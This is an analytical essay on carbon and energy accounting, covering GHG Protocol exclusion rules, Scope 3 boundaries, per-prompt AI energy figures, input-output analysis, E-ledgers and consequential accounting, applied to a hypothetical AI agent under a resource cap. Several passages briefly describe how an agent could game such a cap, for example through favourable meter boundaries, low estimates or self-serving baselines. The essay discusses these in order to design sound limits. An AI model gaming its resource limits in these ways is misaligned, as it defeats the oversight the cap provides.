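A company can't know what share of its emissions it has reported unless it knows the total. The draft has it estimate the total roughly and then leave out no more than 5% of the estimate. In the draft's example, a company estimates that purchases unrelated to production make up no more than 1% of its required emissions, so it leaves them out and spends its effort on production. It wouldn't need a calculation for items as minor as paper clips and staples.

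The rule is then only as good as the rough estimate. Let $R$ be the emissions a company reports, and assume that this figure is right. Let $\hat{X}$ be its estimate of what it leaves out. The rule requires

$$\frac{\hat{X}}{R + \hat{X}} \le 0.05, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \hat{X} \le \frac{R}{19}.$$

If the company goes right up to this limit, but the true amount left out is $k$ times the estimate, the share it has really reported is

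$$\frac{R}{R + kR/19} = \frac{19}{19 + k}.$$

If a company calculates that its inventory covers 95% of its emissions but has underestimated the excluded emissions by a factor of two, the inventory actually covers 90%. Coverage falls to 79% if the estimate is too low by a factor of five, and to 66% if it is too low by a factor of ten. The estimate also leaves out any emissions that nobody at the company has thought of.

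Under B2, a company may use a rough method to estimate the excluded emissions even if it has better data. It would still have to follow general principles such as accuracy, but a company that wants to exclude a source has a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest estimate. The group also discussed a more basic objection, that a company that has already estimated the excluded emissions might as well report them. The draft's answer is that the exclusion spares companies careful work on small sources. But companies could publish their rough estimates without that work, particularly since another proposed revision would require them to state the type of data behind each figure.

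The 95% also applies only to a list of required activities, not to everything the company causes. Suppose a resin maker estimates that those activities emit 1,000 tonnes, and that hundreds of later uses of the resin emit perhaps 5,000 more, an amount the company can't reasonably estimate. Revision B9 excludes the later uses from the calculation, so the company could comply by reporting 950 tonnes, about 16% of the 6,000-tonne total.

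The rule still improves on the old wording, because an auditor can ask how a company arrived at 3%, whereas "insignificant" is hard to dispute. A cap on an agent would be safer if it counted the rough estimate against the limit instead of excluding the item, because the agent could use any amount of an excluded item without getting closer to the limit.

### The case for a narrower account

Some accountants think Scope 3 is too broad. Michael Gillenwater of the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute argues that nobody has an objective definition of a complete value chain. His *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025) concludes that companies can follow the standard and still produce totals that can't be meaningfully compared, because each company draws its own boundary.

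Comparing a company's emissions from year to year is also difficult. GHG Institute's *Is Scope 3 fit for purpose?*, which Gillenwater wrote with Derik Broekhoff, cites a survey in which 70% of responding companies had recalculated their starting year's emissions within the previous five years. Changes in method prompted half of those recalculations. Even with perfect data, a company's total depends on what many other firms do, which could obscure the effect of its own efforts.

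Gillenwater proposes a *physical inventory*, for which each industry would agree on a fixed list of processes to count. The list should cover enough processes to make totals comparable between a company that outsources as much as possible and one that does as much as possible itself. Chocolate makers, for example, would all count the main emissions from growing cacao, whether or not they owned the farms. A cotton grower wouldn't count the gas that households burn to heat water for washing cotton socks, because no grower would plausibly go into the business of running water heaters or be able to find out how people wash their socks.

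The listed processes should also be physically close to the company's own operations, large enough to matter, and visible enough that most companies can get data on the particular process. An industry could add a rule against two of its members counting the same emissions. A company would use a separate statement to report the effects of its efforts to cut emissions elsewhere, measured against what would have happened without those efforts. Gillenwater concedes that these principles can conflict and that some cases would need expert judgement.

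A narrow account leaves out a lot, however. The GHG Institute itself quotes an estimate that direct suppliers produce only about a third of supply-chain emissions. In GHG Protocol's *Discussion Paper B.1*, a working draft for the group revising the standard, the case for broad coverage is that Scope 3 is often a company's largest source of emissions and may therefore offer its best chances to reduce them. Many respondents to GHG Protocol's survey wanted GHG Protocol to phase in a requirement to report some or all Scope 3 categories. Others replied that companies can't reliably estimate what happens to their products after sale, and some thought a company should count the emissions it controls, not those it only influences.

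The two sides partly want different things from an account. A broad, rough count is useful for finding where most consumption happens. A cap needs a number that somebody can check and that changes with what the agent does, which favours the narrower account. Gillenwater's outsourcing test also prevents the easiest way of evading a cap, because it counts work the agent could have done itself, wherever that work takes place. Consumption further away, such as at the paper mill, would need a separate estimate or go uncounted.

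### The courier, the visitor and the copyist

Boundaries are harder to draw when the activity depends on someone else's decision. Suppose the booklet agent hires a courier to deliver the booklets by car, people drive to the museum because of the booklets, and a stranger who likes the design prints a similar booklet for a jazz festival.

The courier is the easiest case. Petrol for the delivery round is delegated consumption, and a carbon account would list it under transport or purchased services. The courier's drive from home to the depot resembles employee commuting, which has its own category. It is less clear whether the dinner the courier buys with the fee should count, but the 2026 draft may cover it, because its list of possible optional items includes "compensation payments (non-investment)". A sensible boundary for an agent would probably include the work and the travel it requires,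 but not the dinner. If human time is one of the capped resources, the courier's hours also count.

For the visitors' petrol, which is induced consumption, the current Scope 3 standard comes surprisingly close to having a rule. It recommends that companies separately report emissions outside the usual categories, and one of its examples is the travel of people attending events. The draft would put such leftovers in category 16, most of which concerns *facilitated activities*. An activity has to pass three tests to count as facilitated:

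- The company's services, products or infrastructure enable, initiate or influence it.
- The company doesn't own or directly operate it.
- The company earns recorded income from it.

GHG Protocol's new category 16 is meant for companies such as brokers, booking agents and online marketplaces. A broker's fee for arranging the sale of a shipload of oil may depend entirely on the deal, but the present rules give the broker no place to report the emissions. The group considered requiring companies to report facilitated activities, for instance when an activity brings in more than 20% of a company's income. It left most of the category optional because the category is new and mostly lacks agreed calculation methods. A company that does report a facilitated activity should include all of the activity's life-cycle emissions, and may separately show a share proportional to the company's economic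 part in it.

If the museum paid the agent's operator a dollar for each visitor, the drives to the museum would pass all three tests. If an unpaid volunteer ran the agent, the same drives would burn as much petrol but fail the income test. Income is a reasonable test for a company's accounts because it shows a business connection and leaves a record, but it works badly for a cap because an agent can persuade people without earning anything.

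The stranger's booklet also fails the income test, unless the stranger pays for a licence. The draft has a subcategory for licensing, in which the owner of a design may report what licensees do with it. The electricity for the festival's booklets could therefore appear in the first designer's account, but only if the stranger pays for a licence rather than simply copying the design.

Lawyers draw such lines differently. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm that follows, if the second person is deliberately exploiting the situation. In one of their examples, somebody throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and a second person, acting independently, pours petrol on the dying flames. The second person causes the resulting forest fire.

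By this reasoning, the stranger's decision to print a festival booklet breaks the link to the agent. The courier also acts freely, but does what the agent asked. Hart and Honoré treated getting somebody else to act, such as by an order or a reward, as a separate kind of connection that can still make the first person responsible. The museum's visitors fall between these two cases. Truthful booklets inform people and leave the choice to them. If the booklets falsely say that no bus goes to the museum, people who drive haven't made an informed choice, and the link to the agent is much stronger.

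Unlike the law, carbon accounts can include the results of other people's voluntary acts. A carmaker's Scope 3 total includes emissions from the petrol its customers burn, even though every driver freely decides where to go. The difference makes sense because the law assigns responsibility for harm, while a carbon account is partly meant to show where a company could help reduce emissions. A cap on an agent has a third purpose, which is to limit how much the agent causes to be consumed. A very persuasive agent could cause enormous consumption through other people's free and well-informed choices. A cap that excluded voluntary acts would be fairly clear but wouldn't limit that consumption, while including them would require an estimate of what those people would otherwise have done.

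### A boundary around a single prompt

Anyone who caps only direct consumption and leaves out other people's choices still has to decide what to meter. In a Google paper published in August 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues found that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. The figure was 0.10 Wh under the narrower boundary common in earlier studies, which mainly covers the AI chips that process the prompt.

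The larger figure also includes the processors and memory that support the chips, spare machines kept ready in case demand rises, and the data centre's cooling and power conversion. Google holds the spare machines without using them for any particular request, but counts their electricity because the service couldn't stay fast and reliable without them.

Elsworth and colleagues counted only what was under Google's operational control, so they left out the networks that carry a prompt to Google and the user's phone or laptop. They also left out the training of the model, which they deferred to later work, and the network inside the data centre, whose resource use they considered negligible. Someone measuring a prompt's total consumption might well include the user's device.

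Boundaries and test conditions explain much of the disagreement between published figures. Elsworth and colleagues note that two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B differ by a factor of six. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 Wh but didn't explain what that figure covered, so nobody can tell from it whether a ChatGPT prompt uses more energy than a Gemini prompt.

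*In a first, Google has released data* (Crownhart, 2025) called Google's figure the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company. Critics mostly objected to the water and carbon figures. *Google Releases Per‑Prompt Footprint for Gemini Text Queries* (Particle.news) reports that independent researchers faulted Google for ignoring indirect water use and for lowering its carbon figure by counting its clean-energy purchases. *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* (Mytton) also points out that the water figure covers only what the data centres use on site. These objections don't affect the 0.24 Wh figure as a measurement of electricity within Google's boundary. But it is a median for text prompts, so half of those prompts use more, and multiplying it by the number of prompts wouldn't give Google's total.

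It also provides little information about agents. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) points out that an agent can turn one request into several calls to a model, to plan, search and interpret the results. Each call can also be much larger than a chat prompt. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) quotes an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, about 140 times Google's median.

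A direct measurement of an agent gives a still larger number. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 50 programming tasks on a server with two GPUs (the chips that run the model). It used about 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kWh) per task. That is roughly 3,500 times Google's figure for a prompt, but the comparison isn't fair because the agent had the server to itself, whereas a commercial service shares its electricity among many simultaneous requests. Per token of output, the agent used 63 times as much energy as the same server did when it was busy with chat requests. That gap also arose because the model had to read longer and longer texts and paused while the agent ran other software.

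During those pauses, the GPUs' power fell from about 800 watts to 150, while the CPUs kept running commands and tests. A meter on the GPUs alone would have missed 44% of the energy the server used for these tasks and nearly all the work of the agent's tools.

Counting tokens instead would cause different errors. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data on GitHub's coding agent, whose median request contains 68,000 tokens for the model to read, compared with about 1,000 or fewer for a chat prompt. But the system has already processed and stored about 63,000 of those tokens, so the paper treats only the other 5,000 as newly computed input. Using a fixed number of kilowatt-hours per token would therefore greatly overstate the energy needed to read such a request.

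Accounts also need a rule for failed attempts. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), one model finished every task but succeeded at only 76% of them, so its energy per finished task was about a quarter lower than its energy per success. A cap should count failures, since they use electricity too. Splitting work among agents can also increase direct energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups for software work across 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the set-up with multiple agents never used the least energy. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored.

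The choice of meter alone can let an agent use much more energy under the same cap. If the booklet agent ran on a server like the one Luo and colleagues tested, and its 20 kWh cap covered only the energy metered at the GPUs, the server could use nearly 36 kWh before the agent reached the cap. Cooling and other overhead, at the level Google reports for its data centres, would bring the total to about 39 kWh.

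## Adding up consumption along a supply chain

A meter on the booklet agent's server can't record the energy used at the printing firm or at the factory that built the firm's presses. Economists estimate total energy use along a supply chain with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed to study how industries depend on one another. The calculation uses a table of what each industry buys from the others to find how much each has to produce to fill one order.

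### From an order to a total

Suppose an economy has only two industries, printing and machinery. One unit of printing takes 0.1 units of printing (labels and forms, for example) and 0.3 units of machinery to produce. One unit of machinery takes 0.2 units of printing, such as manuals, and 0.1 units of machinery. In the table $A$, each column lists the inputs for one unit of an industry's output:

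$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The agent orders 100 units of printing and no machinery, so the order is $y = (100, 0)$. Total output $x$ has to cover the order plus whatever the industries use up in producing $x$, which is $Ax$. Therefore $x = Ax + y$, and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = (I - A)^{-1} y = \frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 100 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 120 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix},$$

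where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Filling the order takes 120 units of printing and 40 of machinery. Printers need machines and machine makers need printing, but this loop causes no trouble because the equation solves for both outputs at once.

The last step multiplies each industry's output by its energy intensity, which is the energy the industry itself uses per unit. With 2 kWh for printing and 0.5 kWh for machinery, the order takes

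$$2 \times 120 + 0.5 \times 40 = 260 \text{ kWh}.$$

These figures are invented, and are far higher than the 5 kWh assumed earlier for the press. The agent and its subagents have already used 11 kWh, so the agent's total becomes 271 kWh, against a cap of 20 kWh. The 9 kWh left under the cap before printing would have covered three units. Whoever chose the cap was probably thinking of servers, and a cap that covers the supply chain needs a different number. The 271 kWh also excludes the energy used to make the agent's own servers.

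The same table works for other resources. Human time, for example, can be counted by replacing kilowatt-hours per unit with working hours per unit and leaving the rest unchanged. The calculation assumes that doubling an order doubles every input along the supply chain, and it leaves out how markets react to a purchase.

### Stopping early

Someone without the table could ask the printer about its energy use, then ask the printer's suppliers, then theirs, and give up at some point. In the mathematics, this means adding up the series

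$$x = y + Ay + A^2y + A^3y + \cdots$$

one term at a time. Each term is a tier of the supply chain.

| Tier | Printing | Machinery | Energy (kWh) | Running total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order itself | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Inputs to the order | 10 | 30 | 35 | 235 |
| Inputs to those inputs | 7 | 6 | 17 | 252 |
| All further tiers | 3 | 4 | 8 | 260 |

Stopping at the printer leaves out 23% of the energy. Including one more tier reduces the gap to 10%, and including two more reduces it to 3%. Analysts who study products process by process call this gap *truncation error*.

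Real supply chains have many more branches, and the gap closes more slowly. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, found that truncation error varies by product but can be around 50%. Using Australian data, Lenzen reports in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI* that following a product's inputs back two tiers means examining about 10,000 of them, yet typically captures only 50 to 80% of the energy. For electricity generation, one tier is enough.

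Counting more tiers closes the gap faster for some products than for others, so cutting every chain at the same tier doesn't make products comparable. Lenzen's example is a plastic bottle and a glass one. An agent that compared two purchases this way might choose the one with more of its consumption beyond the cutoff. Companies following the 95% rule in the GHG Protocol's draft have a related problem, because a rough estimate that stops after a tier or two overstates their coverage.

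The size of the error from leaving out tiers is uncertain, because nobody has measured a complete supply chain to compare with. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis*, point out that most published estimates use an artificially constructed complete system instead. They got considerably different errors from the same table by changing the modelling choices, while stricter rules about what an analyst may leave out had only a limited effect. Leaving out tiers always makes the total too low, so an agent could exceed a cap on consumption while its estimated total stays below it.

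A cap could instead use an upper bound on the missing part. In the example, one unit of output never needs more than 0.4 units of inputs, so each tier is at most 0.4 times as large as the one before. The last tier counted separately contains 13 units, which means that all later tiers together contain at most

$$13 \times (0.4 + 0.4^2 + \cdots) \approx 8.7 \text{ units}.$$

Even if each of those units took 2 kWh, the total would be at most about 269 kWh. In a real economy the bound would be much looser, because some industries spend most of their revenue on inputs and a few use enormous amounts of energy.

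### One supplier and the average supplier

An input-output table covers every tier, so it avoids this truncation error. It has other errors, because its entries are industry averages and mostly measure trade in money. In Lenzen's example, an aluminium smelter and a travel agency each spend 100 Australian dollars on electricity, and the table treats them as buying the same amount of energy, although they pay very different prices. The table also puts navy vessels and aluminium dinghies in one industry. A table for a single country usually assumes that foreign factories use as much energy as domestic ones, which Lenzen thought could cause errors of 50% in the entries for imports.

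Individual entries in the Australian table mostly had standard errors of 20 to 80%. The energy totals per dollar had standard errors of only about 10 to 20%, because random errors partly cancel when many entries are added together. Lenzen lacked the data to include the error from differing prices. Majeau-Bettez (2016) argues that when such tables violate physical balances, the core problem is overly broad product groups, whatever units the table uses. If a group contains both dinghies and warships, measuring it in kilograms instead of dollars still treats them as one product.

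The error of 10 to 20% applies to the average dollar spent in an industry, so it understates the uncertainty for an agent, which buys from a particular firm. Lenzen used data on factories, transport operators, pulp mills and power plants to fit a rule that the spread among producers grows with the logarithm of their number. The fitted constant of 0.2 implies that in an industry with 100 producers, the standard deviation is $0.2 \times \ln 100$, or about 92% of the average.

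A *spend-based* figure multiplies the price by an industry average, so it can't show that one supplier uses more energy than another for the same work at the same price. Suppose two printers each charge $500 for 100 units. The first printer's job takes 160 kWh, including everything upstream, and the second's takes 360. If the industry average is 0.52 kWh per dollar, the agent would count 260 kWh for either. If the first printer then raises its price to $600 to pay for its efficient presses, its count rises to 312 kWh, and an agent trying to stay within an energy cap would choose the second printer, even though its job takes 200 kWh more.

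*Supplier-specific* data solve this problem only if they are specific enough. If a firm prints booklets and also runs a foundry, its company-wide average is of little use to someone buying booklets. GHG Protocol has drafted a rule that would let companies use a supplier's company-wide figure only if the supplier is homogeneous, meaning its products are much alike.

### Shared processes and long-lived machines

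Even a supplier that meters all its consumption has to divide the total among its products. Suppose a paper mill uses 1,000 kWh in a process that yields 800 kg of paper and 200 kg of a by-product for making glue. Dividing by weight assigns 800 kWh to the paper. If the paper brings in 90% of the revenue, dividing by revenue assigns it 900 kWh. When a mill can't make one product without the other, no measurement can show which answer is right.

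For a cap, it matters more that everyone uses the same rule. If the mill gives paper buyers a figure based on weight and glue makers a figure based on price, it passes on 800 + 100 = 900 kWh, and no customer's account includes the other 100 kWh.

In *E-ledgers Carbon Accounting* (2026), Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Karthik Ramanna of Oxford borrow rules from cost accounting. A firm must assign all the emissions that come with its inputs to some output, and similar units made in a similar way must get similar figures. Emissions from a shared process should be divided according to what caused them. A ship carrying iron ore and coal would divide its fuel use by the weight, volume and distance of each cargo. This works well for a ship, whose fuel use depends on what it carries, but less well for a process that yields its products in fixed proportions. Kaplan and Ramanna think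 causal reasoning can also guide the harder case of dividing crude oil among fuels, lubricants and asphalt.

The energy used to make machines and buildings also has to be divided among the goods they help produce over the years. Suppose it took 50,000 kWh to make a printing press that should print a million units over ten years. If the printer spreads the energy evenly over units, each unit is assigned 0.05 kWh, and the agent's order of 100 booklets is assigned 5 kWh. If the printer spreads it evenly over years, each year is assigned 5,000 kWh, so in a bad year with only 20,000 units, the same order would be assigned 25 kWh. Kaplan and Ramanna allow either method if the firm can defend it and an auditor certifies it. If the firm scraps the press early, both methods leave some of the energy unassigned to any customer.

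Input-output tables also need to account for capital goods. Lenzen specifies that $A$ should include purchases of these goods as well as day-to-day inputs, since otherwise the total omits the presses and buildings.

### Passing the count along with the goods

*Accounting for Climate Change* (Kaplan and Ramanna, 2021) proposed a way to track greenhouse gas emissions that would make it unnecessary for buyers to investigate their supply chains. Each firm measures its own emissions, adds those that arrived with its purchases, divides the total among its products, and passes each customer the share that belongs to the goods. Financial accounting handles costs the same way. A carmaker doesn't ask what the mine paid for diesel, because the price of the steel already includes the mine's costs. Kaplan and Ramanna called the amount of emissions on a firm's books its *E-liability*, and now call the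 system E-ledgers.

The method works equally well for kilowatt-hours. Here is a chain of three firms, with new invented figures and wood that arrives at the mill with no energy attached:

1. A paper mill uses 6,000 kWh to make 10,000 kg of paper, so each kilogram carries 0.6 kWh.
2. A merchant buys 500 kg. The mill takes 300 kWh off its ledger and the merchant adds 300 to its own. Transport and storage use another 50 kWh, so each kilogram now carries 0.7 kWh.
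3. A printer buys 100 kg and takes on 70 kWh. It uses 130 kWh to print 200 units, so each unit carries 1 kWh.
4. The agent buys 100 units and adds 100 kWh to its count.

Afterwards, the ledgers look like this:

| Holder | Received (kWh) | Own use (kWh) | Passed on (kWh) | Still held (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mill | 0 | 6,000 | 300 | 5,700 |
| Merchant | 300 | 50 | 70 | 280 |
| Printer | 70 | 130 | 100 | 100 |
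| Agent (this order only) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last column adds up to 6,180 kWh, exactly what the three firms used. The printer never had to contact the mill. If the printer had subcontracted the printing, the subcontractor would have passed on its energy count with the finished booklets, so outsourcing wouldn't have lowered anyone's count.

Kaplan and Ramanna also argue that the system discourages cheating, because a firm that passes on too little is left with a growing balance on its own ledger, while one that passes on too much annoys its customers. But a firm that underreports its own use can pass on too little without building up a balance, because the missing energy never entered its ledger. Auditors would have to catch that, for example by comparing reported emissions with the firm's purchases of fuel and materials. Kaplan and Ramanna want them to check each firm's direct emissions,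 how it divides emissions among its products, and what it transfers to customers.

### Suppliers that don't take part

The accounting fails if the merchant keeps no ledger. GHG Management Institute's *E-liabilities* calls the system brittle because each company depends on every company upstream. It also warns that firms might draw their boundaries so that some emissions go unrecorded. The World Resources Institute, which helps run the GHG Protocol, notes in *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting* that a large company can have up to 100,000 suppliers, and doubts that so many would join without a law requiring it.

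Kaplan and Ramanna reply that the system can start with a few firms. At first, each firm combines measurements of its own emissions with industry averages for its purchases. Its customers use the improved figures in the next round, and so on. They cite a 2024 simulation by von Kalckreuth in which as few as five rounds gave figures accurate enough for an audit, assuming the number of participating firms grew geometrically.

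The two-industry example shows why so few rounds might be enough. Let $m$ be the row of true energy totals per unit and $q$ the row of direct intensities, so that $m = q + mA$. If firms start with a wrong estimate and recalculate with this formula, each round multiplies the errors by $A$. No column of $A$ adds up to more than 0.4, so the largest error shrinks by at least 60% each round, and at most about 1% of it remains after five. This assumes that every firm takes part and measures its own use correctly. If a firm stays out, more rounds won't remove the error this causes.

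The first pilot, in 2022, was for an ordinary car tire made by GT Tire in Indonesia. The tire had more than 200 suppliers of raw materials, and the project team focused on four materials that made up 86% of its weight. The team had a first figure in less than two months. WRI objects that the team covered only four of 200 materials and still had to use some published estimates. Covering 86% of the weight is a fair answer to the first objection, although a material's share of the weight can differ from its share of the emissions.

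When the team asked suppliers about alternatives, one proposed a carbon black (the powder that strengthens rubber) with 38% lower emissions, and another proposed a recycled steel with 43% lower emissions. Neither option would have been visible in an industry average. Altogether, the team thought it could cut the tire's emissions by 22%, at a price about 30% higher. These figures are suppliers' claims and a project team's estimates, reported by the method's inventors, so they are better evidence that the data can be useful than that the data are right.

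Confidentiality is another obstacle, because suppliers may not want to reveal how they make things or whom they buy from. Kaplan and Ramanna suggest digital tokens that record who audited a figure without exposing the production methods behind it. They acknowledge that this technology can itself use a lot of energy.

### What happens after the sale

A ledger that follows goods from supplier to customer ends at the final sale. An oil company would pass on the emissions from drilling and refining, but the emissions from burning the petrol would not appear on its ledger. WRI says sold products typically account for 90% of an oil and gas company's total emissions. Brander and Gatzweiler, in *A commentary on E-liability*, welcome the requirement that suppliers give customers their data, but conclude that the method's new features cause a "detrimental loss of information", particularly about emissions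 after sale.

Kaplan and Ramanna partly answer this in a 2026 paper that records consumers' purchases, and the fuel consumers burn, on a ledger kept by the country or city where they live or shop, so the emissions are counted somewhere. WRI also describes a working paper in which firms would publish the energy performance of products whose energy use depends on the firm's design. Firms would report this per product, not as a total, and WRI objects that the rule covers only goods sold to consumers.

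The omission matters less for a cap on an agent when the agent is buying. The booklets use no energy once printed. But if an agent designs petrol generators and sells thousands of them, an E-ledger would clear the agent's account at each sale, just before most of the consumption starts.

### Carbon Measures in 2026

The proposal now has powerful supporters. Carbon Measures, a business coalition for ledger-based carbon accounting, announced its launch on 20 October 2025 in *Press Release from Business Wire* (2025). Its founding members include ExxonMobil, BASF, Banco Santander and the mining company Vale, according to SDG News' *Global Business Leaders Launch “Carbon Measures” Coalition to Establish Common Framework*. The coalition and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) have set up an expert panel to develop the method. The panel had 21 members in March 2026, according to ICC's *Final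 appointments to Technical Expert Panel on Carbon Accounting announced* (2026). Ramanna co-chairs it with Amy Brachio, who runs Carbon Measures.

In July the panel published its principles in ICC's *Mission, Opportunity, and Principles* (2026). Two of them are that each unit of emissions belongs to "one and only one entity at any point in time" and that all entities' accounts must add up to the system total. In the work plan in ICC's *Technical Expert Panel on Carbon Accounting*, the accounting standards come after the principles, followed by plans for introducing the standards product by product. In September, ICC and Carbon Measures' *Press Release from Business Wire* (2026) named Iván Duque, a former president of Colombia, as chair of a new advisory group.

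Kaplan and Ramanna wrote in 2021 that the GHG Protocol had "serious conceptual errors". The ICC now describes the panel's work as complementary to the Protocol, but Zuckerman (2026), in *Time Lauds Head of ExxonMobil Anti-Climate Initiative as a “Climate Leader”*, argues that the framework would move responsibility from oil companies and carmakers to consumers. Toyota, a member of the coalition, would no longer have to account for the exhaust from its cars. Zuckerman, who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, also points out that ExxonMobil sued California over its emissions disclosure laws in the week Carbon Measures launched. The members' motives don't affect whether the arithmetic is sound, but they are a reason to watch which emissions the final standard leaves out.

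### What an agent could do before it buys

An agent ordering booklets needs consumption data before all the world's suppliers have adopted ledgers. *Principles for accurate GHG inventories and options for market-based accounting* (Brander and Bjørn, 2023) offers a workable rule for choosing that data. If a buyer can trace a product to its specific source, it should use the figure for that source. Otherwise, it should use the average for the narrowest group of sources to which it can trace the product, such as steelworks in one region rather than worldwide.

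| What the agent can find out | What it would count | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price | Price times the industry's energy use per dollar | This printer may be far from average |
| The region or type of printer | The average for that group | Differences within the group |
| The printer's metered use for the job | That figure plus industry averages for its inputs | The printer's own suppliers may be far from average |
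| Audited figures from every tier | The amount passed on with the booklets | Rules for dividing shared processes, and false reports |

The third row probably describes the best an agent can do today with a cooperative supplier. In the two-industry example, suppose the printer's meter shows 150 kWh for the job instead of the average 200. The agent still uses the table's 60 kWh for everything further upstream, so its total is 210 kWh. If the upstream figure is wrong by half, the total is off by 30 kWh, or 14%. If the agent knew only the price, and printers varied as much as Lenzen's rule implies for 100 firms, the standard deviation for the printer's part alone would be about 184 kWh.

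A supplier that reports nothing shouldn't get the average figure. Otherwise, efficient printers would report and wasteful ones wouldn't, and the average would be too low for the wasteful ones. Kaplan and Ramanna mention assigning non-reporting suppliers a figure from the high end of their industry's range. That would make the agent's count too high for some purchases, but overcounting is less of a problem for a cap than undercounting, and a printer could lower its figure at any time by sharing its data.

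The agent also needs an energy figure before printing starts, when there is nothing to meter yet. It could reserve a high estimate and replace it with the printer's figure later, as budget ledgers inside a computer system do with payments. But if the job uses more than the agent reserved, the agent will find out only after the energy has been used. To keep to its cap, the agent would need the printer to agree in advance to a maximum in kilowatt-hours, and to stop printing if it reaches that limit.

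## What would not have been consumed otherwise

The 260 kWh for the booklet order is an attributional figure. A consequential account would instead measure how much the order changes total consumption. For an action $a$, the count is

$$C(a) = T_{\text{with } a} - T_{\text{without } a},$$

where $T$ is everybody's total consumption over some chosen period.

The distinction between the two counts comes from life cycle assessment, in which analysts add up a product's environmental burdens from raw materials to disposal. *Attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (2020) explains that an attributional assessment uses average data, while a consequential one ideally uses data on the producers whose output would change. The Danish EPA's *Market information in life cycle assessment* phrases the attributional question about the past as "Who shall we blame for the way things are?"

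### The argument for counting only the difference

Someone who wants an agent's cap to use the consequential count could argue like this:

1. The cap exists to limit how much the agent adds to the world's consumption.
2. If somebody would have used a kilowatt-hour whatever the agent did, the agent hasn't added it.
3. If nobody would have used it without the agent's action, the agent has added it, no matter whose meter recorded it.
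4. The cap should therefore count every kilowatt-hour that the agent's actions add, and nothing else.

*Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues, 2018) similarly concludes that a responsible company must always answer for what its decisions change, and may choose to answer for the rest of its supply chain as well.

An example about fish shows why this is attractive. A food company buys wild fish from a trawler that damages the seabed. If it switches to farmed fish, its attributional count of trawling damage falls to zero. But wild fish is cheaper, so other companies would probably buy the trawler's catch, and the seabed would be damaged just as much. Paying the trawler to use gentler gear would do more good. The example comes from *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burritt and Christ, 2019), which otherwise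 criticizes Weidema's position.

Their main objection is that consequential counts don't add up. They imagine a market with four producers, which enter production in a fixed order as demand rises:

| Producer | Units made | Emissions per unit (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A, B and C are at full capacity, so any extra demand goes to D. A buyer who picks A's product takes it from another customer, who then buys from D, so the purchase adds D's 10 kg of emissions rather than A's 5. If all 45 buyers count their purchases this way, they report a total of 450 kg, although the producers emit only 315.

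An overcount like that would make caps too strict, which is tolerable. But if D emitted 4 kg per unit, the result would be an undercount. The buyers would report 180 kg while the producers emitted 255 kg, so every buyer could stay within a cap while the group exceeded the sum of the caps. Adding the buyers one at a time would give the right total, but each buyer's figure would then depend on the order in which they were added.

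The baseline is a separate difficulty, because nobody can measure what would have been consumed if the agent hadn't acted. Choosing a baseline also takes judgement. Without the agent, the museum might have printed no booklets, or an employee might have ordered 80. In the second case, the agent is responsible for only 20 of its 100 units. An agent or operator that wants a low count therefore has a reason to claim that somebody else would have done the job.

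A count can also change because other people change their behaviour. *The Climate Impacts of Bioenergy Systems Depend on Market and Regulatory Policy* (Lemoine and Kammen, 2010) found that electricity from plant matter could reduce emissions if it displaced coal power but increase them if it displaced wind power. The power station might burn the same fuel in both cases. Likewise, an agent could exceed a consequential cap because the electricity market changed, even if the agent did nothing differently.

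I don't think these objections refute the argument, which is about what a cap should measure and not how easily anyone can measure it.

They make it hard to use the consequential count alone. A cap may also have to keep a group of agents within a shared total, and it needs a number that somebody can check. The argument leaves out both requirements when it describes what a cap is for.

Brander and colleagues would have a company set its targets with an attributional account, then use a consequential assessment to check that a planned change doesn't raise consumption elsewhere. Weidema replied in *Social responsibility is always consequential*. According to Stridsland, Løkke and Sanderson (2023), in *Time to Move From Accounting to Decision Support?*, both sides agree that decisions need a consequential assessment but disagree about whether anyone also needs an attributional account. Attributional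 counts are worth keeping for a cap that covers several agents, because they can add up to the actual total.

### What one more order does to a market

When the agent buys printing, it pushes the price up slightly, so printers produce more and some other customers buy less. The supply elasticity $\varepsilon_s$ is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity $\varepsilon_d$ is the percentage change in the amount customers buy for the same price rise, and it is normally negative.

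Suppose the market sells $Q$ units and the agent's purchase of one more unit raises the price by a small fraction $p$. Printers add $\varepsilon_s Q p$ units and other customers give up $|\varepsilon_d| Q p$. The agent's unit has to come from one of these sources, so

$$\varepsilon_s Q p + |\varepsilon_d| Q p = 1,$$

and the increase in output is

$$\varepsilon_s Q p = \frac{\varepsilon_s}{\varepsilon_s + |\varepsilon_d|}.$$

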